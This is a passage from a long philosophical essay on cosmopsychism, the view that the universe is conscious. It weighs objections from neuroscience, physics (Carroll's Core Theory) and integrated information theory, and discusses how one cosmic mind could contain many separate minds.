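"All explanations come to an end somewhere," Nagel writes, a line Buckareff quotes against Leidenhag. Swinburne's explanation ends with God, whose existence he does not think is logically necessary. Leidenhag says that God had to exist, but nobody can see why, just as Goff cannot see why the universe had to exist. Nagel would have to accept without further explanation that nature favours life and not, say, crystals. Simpson would have to accept the same about the form of the cosmos, and Leslie would have to accept that an ethical need for something can sometimes produce it. Mulgan has to leave open what the purpose is.

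Each of these views leaves something unexplained, but so does physicalism, so this doesn't count much against any of them. It matters more whether the unexplained part already contains what it was meant to explain. A basic tendency towards life comes close to restating the fact that there is life. Swinburne's God and Goff's universe do better, because a mind that recognises value will favour life if life is valuable, and we don't have to build life into the description of that mind.

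## The case that the universe has no mind

A universe can recognise value only if it has a mind, and sceptics think what we know about minds and physics is evidence against it having one. Some of their objections apply to any conscious universe, and others apply only to one that thinks or makes choices.

### No brain, no senses, no memory

Every mind we know of depends on a working brain, and on specific activity in it. An anaesthetic can make you unconscious within a minute, even though all the matter in your brain is still there. Damage to a small area towards the back of the brain can leave people unable to see colour, though they still see shapes. Having many neurons isn't enough. The cerebellum contains about four fifths of the neurons in the human brain, yet people born without one are conscious.

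Apart from the animals in it, the universe has nothing that resembles this activity. It has no sense organs, and nobody has found a place where it stores memories or a process by which it compares options. Sceptics think we have no more reason to expect a mind without a brain than to expect fish on a planet without water.

Evolution gives critics another reason to doubt that the universe has a mind. In *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, the philosopher Walter Veit argues that feelings evolved because animals have to weigh very different needs against one another. A hungry animal that has seen a predator needs a common measure for hunger and danger, and Veit thinks that feeling good or bad is that measure at work in the brain. The universe doesn't have to eat or escape from anything, so it would have no use for feelings of this kind.

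Cosmopsychists agree that human experience depends on the brain, but they deny that all experience does. In *Putting Consciousness First*, a set of replies to critics, Goff notes that researchers must rely on outward signs of consciousness, such as what people report. An experience that nobody could report would never appear in their data. This is true, but it means only that the data can't rule out the universe having experiences, and it gives us no reason to believe that it has them. The reply is also much more convincing for experience alone than for thought. We have a fair idea of how brains remember and plan, and both take a lot of machinery, so a universe that plans without any would be quite unlike every planner we know.

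### Galaxies and neurons

Some people think the universe has something like a brain. Galaxies lie along enormous filaments that meet in dense clusters, and pictures of this cosmic web closely resemble those of brain tissue. In 2020 the astrophysicist Vazza and the neurosurgeon Feletti measured how similar the two are in *The Quantitative Comparison Between the Neuronal Network and the Cosmic Web*.

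They compared thin slices of human brain tissue with slices of a simulated universe, calculating how much of the unevenness in each slice came from clumps of each size. After a preliminary look at the results, they lined up the two scales so that 1.6 millimetres of brain corresponded to 100 megaparsecs of space, or about 326 million light years. The curves of unevenness against size then agreed closely over a nearly hundredfold range of sizes, but not at larger sizes. Clouds, tree branches and turbulent water gave differently shaped curves, which suggests that the method doesn't make everything look alike.

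Vazza and Feletti then marked the densest spots in each slice and linked any two that were close enough together. Each spot had an average of about four links in the cosmic web, about five in the cerebral cortex and two to four in the cerebellum. In all three, the links were far more clustered than in a random network.

These links are not the connections between neurons, since two neighbouring neurons may have no connection, while a neuron can send signals to a distant part of the brain. Vazza and Feletti stress that their method misses such long-range connections, so it leaves out most of what lets a brain process information. The closest match was also between the cosmic web and the cerebellum, and people can be conscious without a cerebellum. The tissue itself had been removed during operations on patients with tumours and then preserved in formalin. It resembled the cosmic web even though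 it was no longer part of anybody's mind, so the resemblance can't be what makes a brain conscious.

The paper also compares memory. By one estimate, the connections between neurons in a human brain can store about 2.5 petabytes, and by another, describing how matter is arranged in the observable universe would take about 4.3 petabytes. But only the first number is an estimate of memory. A full description of a sand dune would also take up a lot of space, though a dune has no memory. *AI-Assisted Geometric Analysis of Cultured Neuronal Networks* (2025) extends the comparison to neurons grown in a laboratory, and again finds similar shapes produced by different physics.

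### How fast the universe could think

*Exploring Connections Between Cosmos & Mind Through Six Interactive Art Installations* (2020), a paper on an exhibition about the likeness between the two, reaches a similar view. It points out that the cosmic web can't be a pathway of communication because the distances are far too great.

No signal can travel faster than light, so crossing a region 326 million light years wide takes at least 326 million years. Even ignoring the expansion of space, a signal could have made only about 40 crossings since the Big Bang. In the corresponding 1.6 millimetres of brain tissue, a nerve signal moving at one metre per second makes 40 crossings in less than a tenth of a second. On this comparison, the region has had time for about one brief thought. The observable universe is far larger, with a radius of about 45 billion light years. Because its expansion is speeding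 up, a signal sent now would never reach many of the galaxies we can see.

This rules out a cosmic mind that works as ours do, by passing signals between its parts. Entanglement doesn't get around the limit, because entangled particles give matching results but can't carry messages. The limit doesn't rule out an experience that the universe has as a whole without assembling it from parts, which is what most cosmopsychists believe in.

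On Goff's view, the universe both has experiences and makes a choice within its first 10⁻⁴³ seconds. Light travels about 3 × 10⁻³⁵ metres in that time. No signal could have coordinated the choice across the whole universe unless the universe was smaller than this or the speed of light was not yet a limit. Goff can answer that a single agent with no basic parts has nothing to coordinate. His later, Bohmian version handles this objection better, because its wave function guides all the particles without sending signals between them.

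### Whether physics leaves anything for consciousness to do

In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, the physicist Sean Carroll argues that we already know all the physical laws that matter for human behaviour. They make up the Core Theory, which combines the standard model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for places where gravity is weak. Experiments have confirmed it for energy transfers of up to 10¹¹ electron volts between particles. Chemical reactions in the body involve less than 10² electron volts, so the theory could fail in the brain only if physicists had overestimated its range by a factor of a billion.

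Carroll then presents anyone who adds consciousness to basic physics with a choice. Either consciousness changes what particles do, or it doesn't.

Suppose it does. Consciousness might change the rule that gives the probability of a measurement result *a* by squaring its number in the quantum state, ψₐ:

p(a) = |ψₐ|² becomes p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ)

Here M stands for something mental, and f for a new rule that depends on it. Such a rule could alter chemical reactions in a brain without affecting laboratory equipment. But a serious proposal would have to specify f, M, and how M changes over time. Electrons also can't have moods that vary independently of their physical state. To calculate how particles scatter, physicists add up contributions from every internal state a particle can have, so if electrons could be happy or sad, experiments would already have shown it.

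Carroll admits that particle experiments, which involve a few particles at a time, don't strictly rule out a new law that applies only in very complex systems. But in the Core Theory, what a field does at a point depends only on the fields at that same point, so an electron follows the same equations in a rock and in a brain. A brain is also nearly empty space by the standards of particle physics, and nothing about it suggests that the equations should fail there.

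If consciousness instead changes nothing, Carroll argues, it can't explain why we talk about our feelings. In a world without experience, a zombie Carroll would write the same article, and a zombie Goff would write the same books and insist just as sincerely that he was conscious. Since zombies would look inward and wrongly conclude that they have experiences, Carroll doubts that looking inward can tell us that we do.

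He also uses the zombie argument's own reasoning against it. It seems conceivable that physical processes are all there is to consciousness. If whatever is conceivable is possible, then this is possible, which makes zombies impossible. So whether you find zombies conceivable depends on what you already think of physicalism, and the thought experiment is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

Goff replies that Carroll has left out the Russellian view. If charge is a form of consciousness, then consciousness is what makes charged particles repel each other. An electron's charge never changes, but Goff sees nothing incoherent in a very simple mind whose experience never changes either.

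This answers the objection that consciousness would have no effects, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about zombies. If some unfeeling stuff had the same structure, its inhabitants would still say they were conscious, so the structure is enough to explain what we say. A Russellian has to reply that our evidence for experience is the experience itself, not what we say about it. That reply will satisfy people who find it obvious, but it won't satisfy Carroll.

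Goff also defends strong emergence, the view that a brain has powers its particles lack. He says such powers would add to the Core Theory rather than change it. But he accepts that predictions from the Core Theory alone would get the positions of some particles in his brain wrong, which is what Carroll means by changing the theory. Goff is more convincing when he says that whether brains have such powers is an open empirical question. A single pixel in a typical brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons, so scans could easily miss them.

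Some physicists agree that the question is open. *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020) says there is virtually no direct evidence that the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) gives significant credence to undiscovered laws tied to consciousness, and mentions a proposal to look for departures from quantum theory on a quantum computer. Finding such departures would seriously weaken Carroll's argument, although it would support dualism as much as panpsychism.

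The Core Theory doesn't cover the Big Bang, so none of this bears directly on the claim that the universe made a choice in its first instant. Simpson argues against Carroll using his account of laws as powers, but Carroll could accept the powers without accepting a cosmic mind.

### Only one mind at a time

Panpsychists often cite integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, because it allows very simple systems to have a little consciousness. But one of the theory's rules counts against cosmopsychism.

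In the theory, a system's consciousness depends on a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how much the system is more than a collection of separate parts. Roughly, you calculate Φ by finding the way of cutting the system in two that would least disturb how its parts affect one another, then measuring that disturbance. If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero and the system as a whole has no experience.

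By this measure alone, a brain, half a brain and a brain with a telephone attached might all be conscious at once. Tononi therefore added an exclusion rule. Where systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Imagine three units, A, B and C. A and B affect each other strongly, and C is weakly connected to B. The values here are invented:

| System | Φ | Conscious? |
|---|---|---|
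| A and B | 2.0 | Yes |
| A, B and C | 0.3 | No, because it overlaps with A and B |
| B and C | 0.3 | No, because it overlaps with A and B |
| A and C | 0 | No, because they do not affect each other directly |

In integrated information theory, adding a weakly connected part to a system lowers its Φ, the measure of how integrated it is, because the part is easy to cut off. Under this theory, two people in conversation can both be conscious because their brains don't overlap. The pair doesn't form a third consciousness, because the sounds passing between them connect the two brains far more weakly than the parts of each brain are connected to each other.

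According to integrated information theory, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ, the theory's measure of integration, is conscious. The universe overlaps with every brain, so if it had a higher Φ than any brain, no brain would be conscious. Since we know that we are conscious, the universe can't be. Its Φ is probably zero in any case, because a cut between regions that can never affect each other makes no difference. Even if entanglement raised the universe's Φ enough to make it conscious in a quantum version of the theory, as a cosmopsychist might hope, we would then not be conscious.

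How much this matters depends on the theory, which is controversial. Scientific American's *Understanding Consciousness Goes Beyond Exploring Brain Chemistry* reports that over 100 consciousness researchers signed a letter condemning it in September 2023. Tononi bases the exclusion rule on the idea that every experience is definite, containing what it contains and no more. But your experience could be definite even if it were also part of a larger one. Oddly, the rule also implies that if engineers gradually connected your brain to other brains, your own consciousness would vanish the moment the whole network's Φ rose above yours, even if hardly anything had changed inside your head. A cosmopsychist can reasonably reject the exclusion rule, but can't then cite the theory as it stands for support.

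### A view that no experiment could test

If consciousness is only the inner nature of what physicists already describe, a conscious universe and an unconscious one will look exactly the same. Panpsychists who propose laws linking physical states to experiences face a similar problem. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) asks how anyone could state or confirm such laws, and from whose perspective.

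The usual answer, as in Nautilus' *A clash of perspectives on panpsychism*, is that panpsychism is attractive because it accounts for the reality of consciousness, not for what we observe. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks only testable claims are worth discussing, since physicalism is also hard to test against panpsychism. But the case for panpsychism then depends entirely on how well it explains consciousness.

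Critics say cosmopsychism explains very little. In *Panpsychism does not solve the hard problem of consciousness*, Tony Sobrado argues that panpsychists only reverse the problem, because they now have to explain how an objective physical world comes from consciousness. He points out that nobody can bring down a plane by wishing. This objection is a bigger problem for idealists like Kastrup than for Russellians, who can say that experience behaves just as the equations of physics describe and that a passenger's wishes are a tiny part of it.

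Mapping Ignorance objects more sharply to Goff's later view that particles do what they feel like doing. It likens this to the explanation, given by a doctor in Molière's play, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The comparison is fair if our only evidence for what a particle feels like doing is what it does. It is less fair to the claim that the universe chose its laws because life is good, since that claim at least gives us reason to expect some kinds of universe more than others.

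Veit (2026), in *Is consciousness everywhere*, compares panpsychists with creationists. He argues that creationists treated every gap in the history of evolution as a reason to reject evolution, and that panpsychists treat the unfinished state of brain science as proof that science will fail. He thinks both groups are protecting something they would rather admire than explain. In *Panpsychism is a New Form of Creationism*, he adds that panpsychism may be a "pseudophilosophy".

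The comparison is unfair to Goff in one important way. Creationists deny a well-supported scientific theory, while Goff accepts what biologists say about evolution and the brain. He would also make his argument even if neuroscience were finished, so its slow progress doesn't help him much. The neuroscientist Christof Koch conceded a 25-year bet with the philosopher David Chalmers that science would have explained consciousness by 2023, but as Veit says, nobody should have expected a complete explanation after only 50 years of research.

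Veit makes a better objection through a story about Goff and Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who spent much of his career attacking ideas like Goff's. On a cruise off Greenland, Goff told Dennett that he could keep all his explanations of how the brain evolved and simply add that these processes have an inner nature. Dennett asked whether there was any grant money for this. When Goff said there was quite a lot, Dennett replied that it sounded attractive, "because there's no work to do!" Dennett had a point, because the addition would not change any experiment in his field. Goff would say that this is not a defect, because his theory is about what experience is, not what it does.

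### What a blind neuroscientist could know

In February 2026, Veit published an essay arguing, against Goff, that science can explain consciousness. Goff replied in the comments, and they argued for five days. Veit later collected the exchange in *My Debate With Philip Goff* (2026) and said that neither of them had really won.

Goff first conceded to Veit that our beliefs about our own experience can be wrong, and that we can't know from our own case what experience is like for every creature. But he argued that a neuroscientist blind from birth will never know what it is like to see red, however much she learns about the brain. He concluded that science leaves out something about that experience.

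Veit answered that a blind woman who had read the science of colour vision would surely understand it better than a blind person who had read none, just as researchers who study bats have a better idea than the rest of us of what it is like to be one. Goff agreed that she could learn how colours are related to one another, but asked whether she would know the quality of red itself. Another reader suggested that doctors might one day repair her sight, but Goff's point was that she would need the repair because reading the science would not be enough.

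Veit also offered Goff a dilemma. If science can't tell us what consciousness is in itself, then either it can't tell us what anything is in itself, or it sometimes can and there is no reason to make consciousness an exception. Goff can accept the first option, since Russellians have always said that physics leaves out the inner nature of everything. But this reply shows how much his case depends on things having an inner nature.

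Elsewhere Veit attacks the idea that we know our experience so well from within that science could never correct us. Scientists have changed what they mean by "energy" and "life", and he sees no reason they can't do the same with "pain". He also asks why philosophers who look inward disagree so much about what they find. In response to similar criticism, Goff says we can be wrong about many details of our experience but not about the fact that it has qualities.

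Goff seems right that the blind neuroscientist would be missing something, and Veit never quite says what she would need to read to get it. But she may lack an ability rather than a fact. The philosopher David Lewis argued that people who see red for the first time gain new abilities, such as imagining red and recognising it again. You can know every fact about cycling and still be unable to ride a bicycle, and nobody concludes that science has left out part of cycling. It is much harder to settle whether knowing what red looks like is just an ability of this kind, because it feels like learning something about the colour.

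Even if Goff is right, the argument is about human experience. It gives us reason to think physical science leaves something out when it describes a person, but people who look inward don't usually find any sign that they belong to a larger mind.

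## How one mind could contain many

If people belong to a larger mind, they must still be able to have minds of their own within it. Someone who accepts only that the universe is conscious has accepted one conscious subject, and must still explain how to get from that one to all the others. This is called the decombination problem, a name Goff credits to Miri Albahari.

### Why a conscious universe is not enough

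One way to state the problem adapts the zombie argument. Imagine a universe whose experience is as intricate as the whole pattern of physical fields, but in which nothing smaller than the universe feels anything. It contains human bodies, and a portion of the cosmic experience corresponds to each of their brains, but no subject has only that portion as its experience. Goff finds this perfectly conceivable in *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*. If it is also possible, a conscious universe doesn't guarantee that anyone else is conscious. Micropsychists face the same problem when they try to explain how conscious particles give rise to conscious people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Solutions to the Subject-Summing Problem* acknowledges.

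The problem can also be stated in terms of unity. If you eat a smoked salmon bagel while listening to the radio, there is something it is like to taste the salmon, something it is like to hear the radio, and something it is like to do both together. In *The Decombination Problem for Cosmopsychism is not the Heterogeneity Problem* (2021), Gregory Miller compares this with Zoë, who feels awe as she looks at the stars, and David, who is hungry and waiting for a barbecue. There is something it is like to have each experience, but nothing it is like to have both together.

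A cosmopsychist who thinks that our experiences are parts of the universe's experience is then in trouble, because these three claims can't all be true:

1. A subject has all its experiences together.
2. The universe is a subject, and Zoë's awe and David's hunger are among its experiences.
3. Nobody has Zoë's awe and David's hunger together.

The claim that nobody has both experiences can be doubted. Zoë knows she doesn't feel David's hunger, and David knows he doesn't feel her awe, but neither can tell whether the universe feels both. In his 2017 book, Goff accepted that it does. He suggested that the universe's experience contains each person's point of view, much as your experience contains sights and sounds.

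### Thinking everyone's thoughts

Albahari argues that no single mind could contain everyone's experiences. Suppose Fiona is terrified that death will be the end of her, while Fred looks forward to being reincarnated. A universe that had both experiences would believe both that there is only one life and that there is more than one. It would also believe both that it was Fiona and that it was Fred.

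The contradictory beliefs alone don't rule out a universal mind. Plenty of people hold conflicting beliefs, and we can describe such people without contradicting ourselves. Goff's 2017 version of the universe was already a mess, so more inconsistencies would hardly matter to that view. Albahari's argument about how the experiences feel is stronger. Fiona's fear feels as it does partly because it fills her mind. In the universe's mind, it would be a tiny fraction of the whole, alongside Fred's excitement and everything else anyone feels, so it may no longer be the same fear.

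She adapted this objection from William James, who in 1909 used a version of it against idealists who believed in an all-knowing cosmic mind. James pointed out that much of what we feel comes from our ignorance. We are curious or doubtful because we don't know the answer, and a mind that already knew everything could not share those feelings. In 2017 Goff could reply that his universe knew nothing, but that reply doesn't fit the universe he described in 2019, which foresees the complete consequences of every choice open to it. Such a universe might know that Fiona is afraid, and perhaps even what her fear is like, but it could hardly be in doubt about what will happen to her. Her doubt is then not one of its experiences, so Goff needs another account of how her mind depends on the cosmic one.

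Some cosmopsychists deny that the universe has our experiences. Itay Shani compares each of us to a vortex in an ocean of consciousness. We get our general capacity for experience and for having a point of view from the ocean, but what goes on inside each vortex is hidden from the ocean. (Shani and Keppler, in *Beyond Combination*, identify the cosmic consciousness with the vacuum state of quantum field theory.) Albahari objects that if the universe is a subject and our experiences occur within its field of consciousness, then it is aware of them, because that is what it means for a subject to have something in its field of consciousness.

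Freya Mathews instead appeals to psychoanalysis and suggests that the parts of the cosmic mind from which our minds arise are unconscious. This explains why the universe doesn't notice our thoughts. But then we need to know how something unconscious gives rise to conscious people, a question panpsychists hoped to avoid.

### A varied mind is still one mind

Yujin Nagasawa and Wager proposed in 2016 that Schaffer had already dealt with the whole difficulty. They pointed out that your visual experience has a left half and a right half, and red regions and green ones, yet it seems to be a single experience that comes before any such division. They suggested that our minds may be segments of the cosmic consciousness in the same way. They also offered the analogy of a perfectly smooth painting, which nobody could assemble out of dots but which could be a section of a larger painting that was just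 as smooth.

Schaffer had to explain how one basic thing could be different in different places, and he suggested several ways to describe this. The universe might have a single property that covers the whole pattern, as a dress is polka-dotted. Or redness might be a relation that the universe has to one place, and yellowness a relation it has to another. Or the universe might be red in a way tied to here and yellow in a way tied to there. Nagasawa and Wager thought the cosmic consciousness could vary in any of these ways.

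Miller accepts that this would work for the qualities of experience, since one mind can certainly contain both a middle C and a toothache. But a difference in quality isn't what separates Zoë from David. If both were hungry and staring at the same grill, their experiences might be exactly alike, and they would still be two people, each having their own experience. The two halves of your visual field are very different, but you see them together, without the kind of boundary that divides you from other people. A mind that varied from place to place would therefore be one mind with a varied experience.

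The cosmopsychist also cannot treat boundaries in consciousness as just another way the universe varies. A dress that is partly white and partly blue is still one dress. But Miller argues that we count subjects by which experiences go together, so a universe with a boundary running through its consciousness would be at least two subjects, and cosmopsychism would be false. He notes that people who think a subject is an animal could disagree, since one animal might have two separate streams of experience. Cosmopsychists, however, normally take consciousness to be essential to a subject.

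This reply to the borrowing from Schaffer seems right, with one qualification. Nagasawa and Wager never claimed that the cosmic consciousness belongs to a subject, and if it belongs to nobody, it could have boundaries. Albahari thinks this idea is nearly empty until somebody explains what such a consciousness would be. It is also unclear why a divided consciousness that nobody has as a whole should count as one mind. A town's residents have many experiences in many places, but we don't conclude from this that the town is conscious.

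The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions another of Miller's proposals, a distinction between absolute and relative unity. A cosmopsychist might use it to say that the universe experiences Zoë's awe and David's hunger together, though neither Zoë nor David does. This is consistent, but it assumes that the awe Zoë feels without David's hunger is the very same experience that the universe feels along with everything else. Albahari's point about Fiona's fear is a reason to doubt this.

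### Patients with several personalities

Kastrup thinks psychiatrists have already seen one mind become many. In dissociative identity disorder, once called multiple personality disorder, a patient has several personalities, known as alters. Kastrup suggests that an alter forms when enough of the links between a person's thoughts break. Part of the mind is then cut off, so nothing in it can evoke anything outside it. He believes living organisms are alters of the universe's mind, which would explain why you can't read anyone else's thoughts.

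Kastrup cites several pieces of clinical evidence. In Morton Prince's study of a patient called Miss Beauchamp, one alter apparently stayed conscious and active even when not dealing with the outside world. Stephen Braude describes alters who struggle for control of the body and play tricks on one another. In 2015 Strasburger and Waldvogel reported on a German woman with several alters, some of whom said they were blind. When a blind alter was in control, the woman's eyes were open, but recordings of her brain's electrical activity lacked the signals that normally accompany sight. The signals returned when a sighted alter took over. In 2014 Schlumpf and colleagues scanned the brains of patients and of actors simulating the disorder, and found clear differences between the two groups.

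These findings make it hard to dismiss the disorder as play-acting, but they are weaker evidence that one subject has become several. A single person's brain might stop processing visual input in one state and resume in the next, and alters who take turns require only one subject at a time. Kastrup needs them to be conscious simultaneously, as you and your neighbour are. The evidence for that comes mainly from clinicians' interpretations of what patients say and do.

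After a festival debate with Kastrup, Goff (2020) defended panpsychism and argued against idealism. In the exchange that followed, he complained that Kastrup had not explained how dissociation works, and so could not fairly criticise panpsychists for failing to explain how minds combine. Kastrup answered in *The irony of Philip Goff's arguments* that we ask for an explanation mostly to find out whether something is possible. We already know dissociation is possible, he argued, because it occurs, whereas nobody has ever met two people who merged into one mind.

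That is a good answer if we agree about what happens in these patients. But a physicalist can explain their several personalities as the product of one brain whose parts no longer communicate normally, without assuming that a subject divides. Kastrup would reject this explanation because he thinks a brain is only the outward appearance of a mind. He may be right, but then the patients support his account of the universe only for people who already share his idealism.

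It is also unclear how many subjects Kastrup thinks there are. In 2018 he wrote that different alters are different subjects, but in his reply to Goff he says that the many subjects are an illusion and there was only ever one. On this view, nothing merges when a patient recovers, just as nothing merges when you wake from a dream. If there is only one subject, though, it has both Zoë's awe and David's hunger, and mistakenly believing that it is two people wouldn't stop it from feeling them together. If Zoë and David are real subjects, we need to know why broken links between thoughts would create a subject, since permanently forgetting a name doesn't create a new person who remembers it.

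### New subjects with borrowed experiences

Goff has since developed his own answer, which he calls hybrid cosmopsychism. He starts from a dilemma. If the universe's experience has to guarantee ours on its own, the objection remains that we can conceive of a universe with that experience in which nothing else is conscious. If extra laws of nature create new minds with new experiences, the causal exclusion problem returns, leaving those experiences with nothing to cause. Goff therefore separates subjects from their experiences. Extra laws create new subjects, but these subjects take over experiences that the universe already had.

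To show what taking over an experience would mean, Goff imagines a witch who often gets headaches and magically passes each one to somebody walking by. The passer-by gets the very same headache, not a new one that feels like hers, and she stops having it. Goff supposes that you similarly have experiences that used to belong to the universe. You gain and lose a few throughout your life, and when you die the universe gets them all back.

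Your brain is much more detailed than your experience. You are not aware of the chemistry of your neurotransmitters, but on Goff's view the universe's experience in your brain includes everything physicists could describe there. So he says there must be two kinds of law. One specifies the exact conditions in which a new subject exists (his localisation principle), and the other specifies which aspects of the universe's experience in that place the subject takes over (his thinning principle).

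Goff explains thinning by describing a person who sees a lake surrounded by trees, with birds flying overhead. Some aspects of that experience then pass to someone else, so that the first person sees only the lake and the second sees only the trees and birds. Each has a thinned-out version of the original experience. Your own experience is supposed to be what remains of the very busy experience in your brain's region once nearly all the detail has gone.

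Scientists would have to discover the actual laws, but Goff illustrates what they might look like by adapting the exclusion rule of integrated information theory. He exempts the universe from the rule, so it can be conscious at the same time as we are, and uses differences in Φ only to locate the other subjects. Each one takes over the aspects of the local experience that support its high Φ. A reviewer worried that this might leave the universe with no experiences, since even a proton may count as a subject by this standard. Goff answered that the universe would keep the experience belonging to the fields in between.

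Hybrid cosmopsychism handles the case of Fiona and Fred well, because only they, and not the universe, have the fear and the excitement. Goff adds that the experience from which their thoughts come is meaningless until the thinning picks out the right patterns. But a universe that chose its own laws would need meaningful thoughts about value and the future. Anyone combining the two theories must add such thoughts to the universe's experience, even though explaining human consciousness doesn't require them. Goff himself says that someone trying to explain only ordinary human and animal minds would probably not attribute intelligence to the cosmos.

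Goff's view is also less simple than Schaffer's monism, in which the universe is the only fundamental thing, because Goff regards subjects that arise through basic laws as fundamental too.

### Would physicists notice?

Goff's main argument for the hybrid view is that it leaves physics unchanged. On this view, the fields that physicists describe are experiences in their own nature. When a new subject takes over some of these experiences, they keep their location and powers, and only the subject they belong to changes. We should therefore expect a brain with a subject to follow the same equations as a rock without one, which fits what Carroll says about the Core Theory.

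This depends on an experience having the same effects whoever has it. The witch's headache would have different effects, since she used to go to her medicine cupboard because of it and now the passer-by goes to his. Goff can reply that in real cases the experience stays in the same brain, attached to the same nerves. But experiences in one mind also seem to work together. You pull your hand off the stove because you feel the heat and can feel where your hand is. These feelings were joined to everything else in the universe's mind, but are joined only to one another in yours. If an experience's effects depend on which other experiences accompany it, creating a subject should change how the body moves, and physicists could in principle detect the change.

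If the localisation law doesn't affect how matter behaves, it doesn't conflict with physics, but then your being a separate subject makes no difference to anything that happens. Without the law, the same bodies would make the same movements and write the same books about what it is like to be a person, though the universe would be the only subject. Carroll's objection about zombies applies here too, although this world, unlike a zombie world, is full of experience.

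Goff discusses a related worry, that universe-wide experiences would control what happens while we only watched. He replies that if an experience can't exist unless somebody has it, then subjects are needed for anything to happen at all. That is true, but the universe could be the subject instead of you. His other reply is that a subject may be just a bundle of experiences had together, in which case you act whenever those experiences cause something. This reply is better because it no longer treats you as a spectator separate from the experiences, but it still doesn't show that the bundle's separation from the rest of the universe makes any difference to what happens.

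A further difficulty is that, after the transfer in the lake example, nobody sees a lake with trees and birds. If the universe's experience is what a field is in itself, and its aspects are now divided between you and the universe, then nobody has the complete experience any more. Goff says the field is unaffected because you and the universe have the experience between you. He has to suppose that the divided aspects still act exactly as the whole did. This isn't contradictory, but nothing we know about experience gives us a reason to expect it.

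He denies that he has rigged the theory to hide a major change in nature. He says physicists describe the world only from outside, so it is no surprise that they miss some facts. That is a fair reply for a Russellian. It also means that no physical experiment could support the extra laws.

### Many points of view from the start

Perhaps cosmopsychists should not begin with a single cosmic point of view. Petersen (2021), in *Non-Constitutive Cosmopsychism*, divides a subject into three components: the thing that has the experiences, a structure that makes it possible to have a point of view, and the content that the subject experiences. The things that have Zoë's and David's experiences are parts of one undivided substance. But the structure gives this substance many centres of experience, of which Zoë and David are two, and what each of them perceives is how other parts of the substance appear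 from that centre. Together, everything that exists makes up an all-encompassing subject.

Petersen avoids having to break up a cosmic mind, because the universe is a single substance with more than one point of view. But it is then unclear whether the universe as a whole is still conscious. If the all-encompassing subject has one experience that includes both Zoë's and David's, the boundary between their experiences is as puzzling as before. If it has no experience beyond the separate ones, it is hard to see what makes it a subject. Saying that a structure produces points of view also explains little until we know something else about the structure.

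### Between one mind and two

*When Counting Conscious Subjects* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025) argues that the number of subjects, meaning groups of experiences that go together, doesn't have to be a definite whole number. Everyone discussed so far has instead assumed that Zoë and David are either one subject or two.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson take one of their cases from the philosopher Luke Roelofs. Surgeons join two conscious brains, one nerve connection at a time, until there is a single mind. If we count two subjects at the beginning and one at the end, either a single connection turned two subjects into one or there were stages in between when the number was not definitely one or two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find it very hard to believe that one tiny connection could do that.

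In another case, two aliens share a scrap of brain tissue. Each has a million experiences of its own, and they share one, the faint sound of a distant motor. These are plausibly two subjects. Now suppose they share a million experiences and differ only in that one sees a green dot and the other a red dot. This looks more like one slightly divided subject, and we can imagine a gradual change from the first arrangement to the second. Such overlaps are possible only if experiences A and B can be had together, and B and C can be had together, without A and C being had together.

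Most people find this impossible to imagine. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that people fail because they try to bring A, B and C together in their own imagination, when in this case nobody has all three together. This failure is therefore not evidence that the case is impossible. That seems right, but it doesn't show that such cases are possible. The nearest real example may be the Hogan twins, whose brains overlap. They have different personalities, but each can report what the other senses. We can't easily tell whether they share one sensation or have two that are alike.

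Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume that human consciousness depends on complicated bodies and brains, and they are not defending a cosmic mind. A cosmopsychist could still borrow the idea of overlap. Zoë's awe might be experienced together with some background experience of the universe, and David's hunger together with the same background, without the awe and the hunger being experienced together. The universe would then be more like a web of overlapping subjects than a single subject. But nothing in Zoë's or David's experience suggests that they overlap at all, so the cosmopsychist would still have to explain why they seem completely separate.

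A cosmopsychist would find it harder to say that there is no definite number of subjects. As Schwitzgebel and Nelson note, many philosophers hold that nothing fundamental is vague. Anyone who agrees, and who thinks the unity of a mind is fundamental, has to conclude that this unity is never vague. Their argument is also awkward for Goff, because his localisation law has to state precise conditions. Under such a law, if surgeons joined two brains one connection at a time, a person would vanish at one particular connection.

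### Compared with the combination problem

In *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?*, Miller considers the decombination and combination problems equivalent because both require one subject to be part of another. Nagasawa and Wager had argued that cosmopsychism was the more attractive view, but Wager later found the hardest versions of the two problems almost identical. Zoë's point of view excludes David's hunger whether the larger mind depends on hers or the reverse.

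For the same reason, a solution to one problem will often help with the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an office chair that weighs forty pounds, with a base and a seat of twenty pounds each. Nobody adds the weight of the chair to the weight of its parts to get eighty pounds, because they are the same weight. Goff and Roelofs have explored the idea that a whole and its parts might share experiences in the same way. If so, both micropsychists and cosmopsychists could use the idea to explain how human minds relate to the particles or universe they derive from. Schreick's *Combination and Confusion* (2025) defends micropsychism by denying that introspection reveals the complete nature of our mental states. A cosmopsychist could likewise deny that introspection reveals where a mind ends.

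Goff does identify one real difference between micropsychism and cosmopsychism. Suppose you feel pain, hunger, excitement, itchiness and disappointment while seeing red, and the six brain states responsible happen to form a circle. You won't experience a circle, because arranging experiences in a shape doesn't produce an experience of that shape. Micropsychists therefore can't explain the shapes and patterns in our experience just by putting together the simple experiences of particles. If the universe has one structured experience, that experience already contains patterns, and thinning only has to pick out some of them. This gives cosmopsychism an advantage if the universe's experience has the structure that physicists find in the fields, which Goff assumes it does.

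The privacy of minds is easier for micropsychists to explain. They take particles to be separate subjects from the beginning, so they only have to explain why some combine, and they can say that Zoë's particles have never combined with David's. Cosmopsychists start with a single mind and have to explain every separation. The hybrid view explains each separation by a basic law, but a micropsychist could adopt similar laws and would lack only the hybrid view's structure. Cosmopsychism may well better explain the patterns in our experience, but it doesn't make the existence of separate minds any easier to understand.

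## Whether fine-tuning is evidence of purpose

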